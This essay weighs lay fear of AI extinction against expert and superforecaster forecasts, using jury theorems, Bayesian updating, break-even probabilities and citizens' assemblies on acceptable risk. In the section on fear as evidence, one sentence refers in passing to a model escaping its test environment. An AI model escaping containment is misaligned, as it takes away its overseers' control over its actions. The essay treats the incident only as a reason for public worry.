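The theorem gives absurd results when applied to AI extinction. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters, 27% said extinction was likely. If we counted everyone else as a vote for "it won't happen" and assumed that each voter was independently right 55% of the time, the chance that the majority was wrong would be less than one in ten million. That shouldn't reassure anyone, and people who worry about AI can't apply the theorem only to polls where a majority is afraid.

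The assumption of independence fails first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence. Even a moderate correlation can make agreement much weaker evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, they will all be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5 in the hidden factors behind their answers, they were all wrong on about one in 66.

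In the encyclopedia's more realistic version of the theorem, a very large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. Once that evidence is held fixed, their remaining errors may be independent, as the theorem requires, but if the evidence is misleading, each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If there is a 70% chance that what the public has seen of AI points in the right direction, and a 30% chance that it misleads, a majority of even a hundred million voters will be right only 70% of the time.

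The newer result, a theorem Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, is about diversity among problem-solvers searching for the best of a set of options. Each solver gets stuck somewhere, but whenever one is stuck short of the best option, some other solver can find an improvement. Under these and a few other conditions, a sufficiently large group of solvers picked at random will outperform an equally large group of the best individual solvers, because the best ones are so similar that they all get stuck in the same places.

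Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who wants citizens' assemblies on AI, uses this result to defend democracy. She argues that a larger group will usually contain more ways of thinking, so many ordinary people deliberating together can make better decisions than a few experts. If this held for AI risk, a large random sample of the public might be a better guide than a panel of specialists.

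In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem has very little content once its errors are corrected. Her example has six kinds of solver, with unlimited identical copies of each. Fifty solvers picked at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always find the best option. The best fifty out of 10,000 will be fifty copies of the best solver, which do no better than one copy. It isn't surprising that six kinds of solver beat one, and real employers or governments can't clone the people they choose from. Thompson also repeated a computer experiment from the 2004 paper and found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than typical random groups, which suggests the benefit came from randomness.

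*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* replies that her mathematical criticisms are wrong or beside the point, but accepts that her remarks on randomness are valuable. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) agrees with her and disputes Landemore's further claim that numbers trump ability.

The dispute over the theorem's mathematics hardly matters for forecasts of extinction, because they don't meet the theorem's conditions. Solvers must be able to recognise an improvement when they reach one. A group looking for the shortest route can measure each suggestion, but a group that moves its estimate of extinction from 3% to 1% can't tell whether the new estimate is better. The theorem fits better with a search for overlooked dangers or better safeguards, where an engineer can point out a weakness in the power grid and others can check it.

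A simpler argument for including different groups does apply to forecasts. If we measure error by its square, the average of several forecasts is at least as accurate as a forecast picked from them at random would be on average. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) uses a comparison of this kind to define a wise crowd. The average of 0.38%, 2% and 3% is 1.8%. If the true risk were 1%, this average would be closer than the experts' or the public's forecast, but not as close as the superforecasters'. If the true risk were 5%, it would be closer than the superforecasters' forecast but further off than the other two. A decision-maker who uses the average avoids the risk of choosing the least accurate group, but gives up the chance of choosing the most accurate one.

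### Lay fear as evidence

Instead of treating the public's answer as a forecast to average with others, a decision-maker can treat it as a fact about the world that needs explaining, much as a doctor treats a patient's pain. The question is then how much likelier this level of fear would be if the risk were high than if it were low. By Bayes's theorem,

new odds = old odds × (chance of this fear if the risk is high ÷ chance of this fear if the risk is low)

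Suppose she thinks that the true risk is either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%, and starts with even odds between them. Her overall estimate is 1.7%. The public's fear then changes it as follows:

| How many times likelier the fear is if the risk is high | Chance that 3% is the right figure | Overall estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 75% | 2.3% |
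| 10 | 91% | 2.8% |

If she also took seriously a risk of 20%, strong evidence could move her further.

The likelihood ratio for public fear is probably not much above 1, because a good deal of fear would exist even if AI were harmless. Films about murderous machines were popular long before anyone had built a capable one, and many people also feared genetically modified food, which has turned out to be as safe to eat as other food. But some of the events that frighten people, such as the model's escape from its test environment, are more likely if AI is hard to control.

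Historians could roughly estimate the ratio by listing technologies introduced in the past century, checking old polls and newspapers for how worried people were, and then seeing which technologies proved very harmful. If people had feared 60% of the very harmful technologies and 40% of the rest, the ratio would be 1.5. The historians would have to choose the list before looking at the outcomes, because fears that came true are easier to remember.

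Anyone who counts public fear as evidence of catastrophic AI risk must also count public calm as evidence against it. If a campaigner raises her estimate because 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk, she would have had to lower it if only 20% did. If she would have dismissed the lower figure as public ignorance, she isn't really treating the public as a source of information.

The ratio should also depend on what the decision-maker already knows. Suppose a prominent researcher's warning doubles the odds that the risk is high, raising the decision-maker's estimate from 1.7% to about 2.1%. A poll then finds that the public has become more afraid, because people heard the same warning. They would have become more afraid whether or not the researcher was right, so the ratio for the poll is 1 and the estimate should stay at 2.1%. If the decision-maker treats the poll as another independent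 warning of the same strength, her estimate will rise to 2.5%. After ten such polls, she would be almost certain that the experts' 3% is right, all because of one person's opinion.

Nobody can correct for this overlap from the percentages alone. Tammet and colleagues show, in a model of overlapping arguments, that combining two arguments into a single number loses the information needed to work out their overlap with a third. Surveys would therefore need to record where each person's worry came from as well as their probability estimate.

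### Trying the decision with each number

Karger is wary of averaging the experts' and superforecasters' estimates, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction and an average wouldn't show it. He suggests working through the decision separately with each group's forecast to see whether the answer changes. Matt Clancy did a study of whether the benefits of scientific progress outweigh its dangers, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. Karger thinks showing this dependence is the most useful thing anyone could do with the forecasts.

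The programme discussed earlier would cut the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth about $30 trillion on the superforecasters' figure, $160 trillion on the public's 2% and $240 trillion on the experts' figure. If it costs $10 billion, a government should fund it on any of the three figures, without having to decide whose forecast is best. Only the answer of 1 in 30 million would change the decision, because the programme would then be worth about $270 million.

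Other decisions do depend on who is right. Karger's example is a policy that aims to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 below 5%. The superforecasters in the XPT put the risk at about 2%, which already meets the target, while the experts put it at 12%, which would have to fall by more than half. With equal weights, the linear pool of the two estimates is 7%, which would require action, and the logarithmic pool is almost exactly 5%. A minister who saw only one of the pooled figures wouldn't know that the policy depended on a disagreement between two groups, or on a statistician's choice of formula.

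If the answer changes from one forecast to another, Karger advises being less confident in whatever the calculation recommends. He also warns that the true risk may lie outside the range of all the groups' forecasts. A careful analyst would therefore repeat the calculation with a figure well below the superforecasters' and another well above the experts'.

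## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

To turn a forecast of catastrophe into a decision, someone has to judge how good AI's benefits would be and how bad the catastrophe would be.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a project brings a benefit worth *B* and has a probability *p* of causing a loss worth *L*. A decision-maker who goes by expected value should proceed only if

*B* > *p* × *L*

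The two sides are equal at the break-even probability,

*p*\* = *B* ÷ *L*

and the project is worth doing only if the chance of catastrophe is lower than that. (If a catastrophe would also wipe out the benefit, *p*\* is *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*), which is almost the same number when the loss is much larger than the benefit.)

Suppose an AI project would save 40 million lives, about two-thirds as many as the world loses each year, but might kill all 8 billion of us. If we count only lives, *L* is 200*B* and the break-even probability is 0.5%. By this measure, the project is worth the risk at the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI, but not at the AI experts' 3%.

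If the public weighs the loss twice as heavily, because extinction would also end everything people hoped to leave behind, *L* becomes 400*B* and the break-even probability falls to 0.25%. Stopping is then the better choice under either forecast, even though neither forecast has changed.

Lay fears about how bad a catastrophe would be therefore affect *L* in the calculation, and hopes affect *B*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. People with similar memories may put a high value on getting cures sooner. If the public valued the benefit twice as highly as in the example, the break-even probability would be 1%, and the two forecasts would still lead to opposite decisions. The public would have to value the benefit more than six times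 as highly as in the example for the 3% forecast to justify going ahead.

| Size of the loss | Break-even probability | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25*B* | 4% | Go | Go |
| 100*B* | 1% | Go | Stop |
| 200*B* | 0.5% | Go | Stop |
| 400*B* | 0.25% | Stop | Stop |

The forecasts lead to different decisions only if the loss is between 33 and 263 times the benefit (1 ÷ 0.03 and 1 ÷ 0.0038). A government might therefore learn more by finding out roughly how people weigh the loss against the benefit than by paying for another year of debate between forecasters.

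*B* and *L* also contain forecasts. Medical researchers should estimate how many lives AI would save, and the public should say how much those lives matter compared with the other things at stake. An official who has already raised *p* because people are afraid shouldn't raise *L* for the same reason, unless people say they would still object at the lower probability.

Adding everyone's benefits together hides who gets them. A call-centre worker who expects to gain nothing from AI has a break-even probability of zero. A government that lets AI development go ahead has decided that other people's gains can justify the risk to her.

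### When the risk depends on how people build AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. He says they therefore have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

We can handle this by applying the break-even rule to the difference between two plans. Suppose that waiting a year to improve safety would lose 5% of the benefit in the example, or 2 million lives. Waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points (2 million ÷ 8 billion). Someone who believes the experts' 3% should wait if the year would remove even a hundredth of the risk, and someone who believes the superforecasters' 0.38% should wait if it would remove about a fifteenth. So even a forecast that justifies going ahead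 rather than stopping can justify going more slowly.

The same approach covers Amodei's worry that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian powers will. If that is true, stopping one company doesn't eliminate the risk, and the company should count only the risk its own decision adds or removes. But every company can make this argument. If five companies each add 0.3 percentage points of risk, and each compares its own share with a limit of 0.5%, all five will go ahead and together create a risk of 1.5%. A limit on acceptable risk therefore has to apply to the total, which no company can enforce alone.

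### Inferring a limit from behaviour or from answers

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using people's existing behavior to estimate how much risk they accept. He assumed that a society finds a tolerable balance between risks and benefits by trial and error. He compared the death rates of activities such as flying, hunting and smoking with the money people spent on or earned from them. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose as from ones imposed on them.

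Road accidents kill about one American in 8,500 each year, which adds up to just under 1% between now and 2100. If people's willingness to drive shows that they accept a risk of that size, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction would be acceptable too. But people choose to drive, and almost nobody would choose an AI catastrophe. Dividing by Starr's factor of a thousand for involuntary risks lowers the limit to about 0.0009%, and 0.38% is more than 400 times that.

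Even with the right adjustment, behaviour probably can't show how much extinction risk people find acceptable. People who drive to work because there is no bus haven't shown that they think the road is safe enough. A society also can't find its tolerable level of extinction risk by trial and error, because no one would survive an error to learn from it.

In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues instead asked people directly about thirty hazards. Participants said that most of the hazards would have to be safer to be acceptable, which counts against Starr's premise that we have accepted the risks we live with.

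Stated preferences are also an unreliable guide to how much extinction risk is acceptable. The college graduates' median estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the researchers changed the question, and their answers about the highest acceptable risk would probably have been just as unsteady. Many people would say "zero", and some would mean it, but a limit of zero would rule out any project that someone could link to a disaster, however far-fetched the link.

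The survey to test for probability neglect, which would tell random groups different chances of extinction, could also describe a specific benefit, such as the 40 million lives. If support for going ahead then rose steeply as the risk fell, researchers could estimate the typical respondent's break-even probability without asking anyone to come up with a tiny number.

AI specialists have no favourite method for deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Basing risk limits on the risks people accept in everyday life scored −0.02, while expert opinion, limits from other dangerous industries and cost-benefit analysis each scored about 0.6.

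### Physicists who set their own limits

Scientists have occasionally had to say how much extinction risk is too much. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discusses an interview about the first atomic bomb tests that the physicist Arthur Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later suggested that Compton had made the number up. The interview caused no controversy when it appeared in 1959, so readers don't seem to have objected to the figure.

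In 1999 and 2000, two groups of physicists considered whether a new collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create a particle that would consume the Earth. Both had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and both used evidence from space to calculate an upper limit on the risk. In its first draft, one group said that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the remark after Kent objected. The other group called an upper limit of 1 in 50 million safe, though a risk that high would mean an expected 120 deaths among the 6 billion people then alive.

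Kent compared these figures with the rules for protecting people from radiation. He calculated that a government equally strict about the end of the world would allow a risk of no more than about 1 in a million billion per year, even if it gave no weight to future generations. The superforecasters' forecast for AI, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 50 billion times higher. It is hard to imagine any evidence that could show a new technology met Kent's standard, so in practice the standard would work as a ban. Compton's limit is about 3 billion times looser than Kent's if we treat the risk from the tests as one year's risk, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is still more than a thousand times above Compton's limit.

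These numbers are too far apart to give AI regulators a limit to copy, but they show that knowing the physics didn't help the scientists decide what risk was acceptable. Kent advised agreeing on limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it.

### Why experts can't leave values out

Experts make some value judgments when they estimate risks, so the work doesn't divide cleanly into estimates by experts and value judgments by the public.

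The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We want more evidence that a medicine isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake "inductive risk".

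Consider an evaluator who has to report whether a new AI model is dangerous. Let *F* be the cost of wrongly holding back a safe model, *M* the cost of wrongly clearing a dangerous one, and *q* the chance that this model is dangerous. She should sound the alarm if

*q* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If clearing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as holding back a safe one, an evaluator should sound the alarm whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should wait until the chance is above 50%. A report that says only "no significant danger found" depends on a judgment about how bad each mistake is, but the reader can't tell what that judgment was.

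Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probability and let others decide. This is good advice for the evaluator, since "8%" is much more useful to a minister than "not dangerous".

Reporting a probability doesn't keep values out of a risk assessment, because values also affect the data behind the probability. Heather Douglas showed this in 2000 using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to classify slides of liver tissue, some of which were ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous slides as tumours makes regulators less likely to miss a real danger, while leaving them out makes needless regulation less likely. Any risk later calculated from the tumour count depends on that choice.

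Surveys of AI experts contain choices of this kind too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Taken literally, that treats a death as equivalent to $100,000. LEAP's question about smaller disasters used 50 deaths or $100 billion, which implies $2 billion per death. Neither team meant to set a price on a life, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the levels on their scale may not be equivalent. But the definition affects the results. Their experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, and readers who picture a million deaths will think that finding is much worse than readers who picture an expensive cyberattack will.

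In 1996 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed a method that allows for this mixture. *Understanding Risk* recommended alternating between analysis, in which specialists calculate, and deliberation, in which officials, specialists and the people affected discuss what to calculate and what the results mean. The public would join the discussion at the start, when someone decides which harms to study, rather than after specialists have calculated the risk.

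For AI, a group of lay people might start by saying they care about permanently losing control to machines as well as about mass death. Forecasters would then estimate the probability of both. The group might notice that the forecasters assumed governments would react quickly to warnings, and ask what happens if they don't. This takes longer than one survey, and the organisers still have to stop participants from arguing for a higher or lower probability because they dislike what the estimate implies. Douglas sensibly holds that values can help to decide how much evidence is enough, but are never a reason to believe that something is true.

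### Exposure, responsibility and consent

The democratic case for giving the public a say is that AI developers are exposing everyone to a risk most people never agreed to.

The study by Saeri and colleagues helps to show who is in this position. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to AI risks and how responsible each group was for dealing with them, on scales from 1 to 5:

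| Group | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People affected by AI who may not use it | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

AI users were about as vulnerable as the other people AI affects, and governments, regulators and standards bodies were about as responsible as the developers. One expert argued that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch between responsibility and vulnerability a form of moral hazard, because those who could prevent the harm don't bear most of it and have commercial reasons to hurry.

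The mismatch alone doesn't show that the public should set the limits. As the study points out, passengers are more vulnerable to plane crashes than the engineers responsible for preventing them, yet few people want passengers to write safety standards. Compulsory standards, inspections and the threat of lawsuits help protect passengers, who can also choose not to fly. Nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe or sue after extinction, so any say people have must come beforehand.

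Developers are as exposed to extinction as everyone else, but they stand to gain more from AI. If a company founder and a bus driver value their own lives equally, but the founder expects 20 times as much personal benefit from AI, the founder's break-even probability of extinction is 20 times as high. The founder could therefore sincerely accept a 2% risk while the driver reasonably refuses anything above 0.1%. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point about Amodei's call for a slower pace. Even if the concern is genuine, Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

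If consent required permission from each of 8 billion people, one refusal would stop everything, including projects that would save millions of lives. Democracies instead let people authorise shared risks through a procedure in which everyone counts. This is weaker than a patient's consent to an operation, because people who lose the vote still bear the risk, but it is much more than people have had so far over AI.

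### Unstable answers, campaigns and people without a vote

One objection is that the public doesn't have settled preferences to consult. Opinions about stopping or slowing AI change with the options in a poll, and a risk limit that depended on the wording would be arbitrary. But the physicists' judgments weren't stable either. One group called a risk limit comfortable, then dropped the claim when a colleague objected. Unstable answers are also a serious problem only when they change the result of the break-even calculation. If one way of asking implied that people weigh the loss 300 times as heavily as the benefit, and another implied 3,000 times, both the 0.38% and the 3% forecasts would still be high enough to favor stopping.

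Campaigns could also capture the process. AI companies can spend money to persuade voters, and groups that want to stop AI can tell them frightening stories. A randomly chosen assembly is harder to lobby than an electorate because campaigners don't know in advance who will be in it, though whoever writes the briefing still has great influence. The present arrangement isn't free of capture either. Of the 98 statements that Schuett and colleagues tested, the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of limits received the second-highest agreement, at 1.54.

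AI could add its own bias to a public consultation. Landemore, who suggests using chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, admits that the chatbots' makers would run the process. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. A model summarising people's opinions might shift them towards its own values. She would therefore treat the result as a first draft that live discussions between people, and later assemblies in every country, could correct or replace.

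Those assemblies are partly a way to give people in other countries a say. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and an American limit on AI risk would bind the other 96% without consulting them. Campaigners at Citizens' Track on AI want community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Landemore expects a global statement of principles to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments harm their reputations by ignoring. That is a modest goal if a laboratory in one country can end the world. Still, people everywhere would have more reason to accept a limit that only Americans chose than one that a single company chose.

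Nobody can consult future people, but a decision-maker can include them in *L*, as Kent suggests. Since there may be a vast number of them, this would greatly lower the break-even probability. They would also gain from the benefits of AI if humanity survived, so they belong in *B* too. Delay would do little harm to people who would be born in the 2200s, while extinction would prevent them from being born, so they would probably prefer more caution than people who are ill today. Patients who can't wait also have a claim, and how to weigh it against the future is a moral question that forecasting can't settle.

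### Who sets the limits now

No government or AI company appears to have let public judgment set a limit on catastrophic AI risk.

Companies write their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they watch for and what they will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. None described a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate. Almost all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on that decision, and the best score was 10%, for a company that referred to research and industry forums. A company might consult people without writing it down, but then outsiders can't check the process. Some frameworks may also have changed since they were scored.

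Some of the companies say what counts as severe harm. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI's refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither framework gives the probability of such harm that the company would accept, so nobody can compare their limits with a break-even probability or a forecast.

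According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. This is practical because researchers can test what a model does more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. But a company that chooses a threshold also chooses a level of risk without stating it. Many companies also measure the extra risk from their model against a baseline, such as what rival models already allow. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's framework let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had released something equally dangerous without them, on the grounds that Anthropic itself would add little risk.

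The law mostly lets AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what the framework promises. Landemore and Audrey Tang point out that independent evaluators also judge companies against limits that the companies define.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI companies, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that settling acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse". The industry's public-input exercises so far have addressed other questions. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation gathered principles for a chatbot's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on them was less biased in some areas than the standard one. OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of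 collecting public input. According to Landemore, Anthropic then wrote its January 2026 guidelines for Claude with a small internal team and a few outside experts.

The closest thing to public input on thresholds was an open online consultation that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran alongside the expert survey by Schuett and colleagues. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. The OECD asked mainly what kind of threshold to use, such as computing power or capabilities, and did not ask how large a chance of catastrophe would be acceptable.

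The experts in that survey firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and leaned against letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They favoured panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They wanted input from researchers (1.43) more than from the general public (0.66), partly because some doubted that the public knew enough. That doubt is reasonable when the task is to choose which dangerous capabilities to test for, but less so when the task is to decide how much risk the benefits are worth.

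### From advice to a binding decision

Lay people could have several degrees of power over the limit:

| Role | What lay people do | Who has the last word | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda | Say which harms and benefits officials must study | Officials | Officials can study a question and then ignore the answer |
| Advising on thresholds | Recommend how much risk to accept, and for what | Officials | Officials can keep only the advice they like |
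| Advice with a required reply | The same, but the government must answer each point publicly by a deadline | Government | The government can give poor reasons |
| Binding decision | Choose, and officials carry it out | Participants | Voters can't remove participants who choose badly |

South Korea has tried something close to the last of these for nuclear power. President Moon Jae-in had promised during the 2017 election to scrap two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but they were already more than a quarter built. The government suspended construction, promised to respect the result of a public deliberation, and appointed a committee to run it. The committee surveyed about 20,000 people and chose 500 of them to study the issue for a month and then meet for a long weekend, and 471 finished.

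In the first survey, 36.6% wanted to complete the reactors, 27.6% wanted to abandon them and 35.8% were undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted to complete them and 40.5% didn't. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. Moon accepted the result, though it went against his own promise, and construction resumed.

This is good evidence that a government can hand a decision about a feared technology to a few hundred ordinary people and then abide by their choice. It also counts against the idea that a lay panel will always choose the most cautious option. It is weaker as a model for AI because the participants chose between two clear options, engineers had decades of experience with reactors, and the worst accident would have left most of the world unharmed. The participants also never had to say what probability of an accident was acceptable. A similar panel could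 decide whether to allow a particular AI project more easily than it could set that probability.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* called for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI in Britain, which could consider questions such as how much risk is acceptable. The call followed a one-day event for 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities and the wider public. The piece cited a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

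A permanent assembly would suit the timetable Xiyue proposes. Before an emergency, citizens would decide what officials may do, such as order a company to shut down a model. Afterwards, they would judge whether the officials stayed within those limits.

For the limit on risk itself, the best place to start seems to be requiring the government to reply publicly to the assembly's recommendation. A binding vote would give a few hundred people power over a danger to the whole world, and no assembly has yet shown that it can handle small probabilities. Advice that nobody has to answer would be too easy to ignore. If the government had to explain why it was accepting more risk than the assembly recommended, voters could judge the explanation at the next election.

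The assembly could recommend two limits on the total risk from all companies instead of a single number. Regulators of other dangerous industries often use this approach. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower limit requires no further reduction. Between the two, operators have to keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Schuett and colleagues found that AI experts supported this approach, with an average score of 0.90. Once citizens had recommended the limits, specialists could work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep the risk below them.
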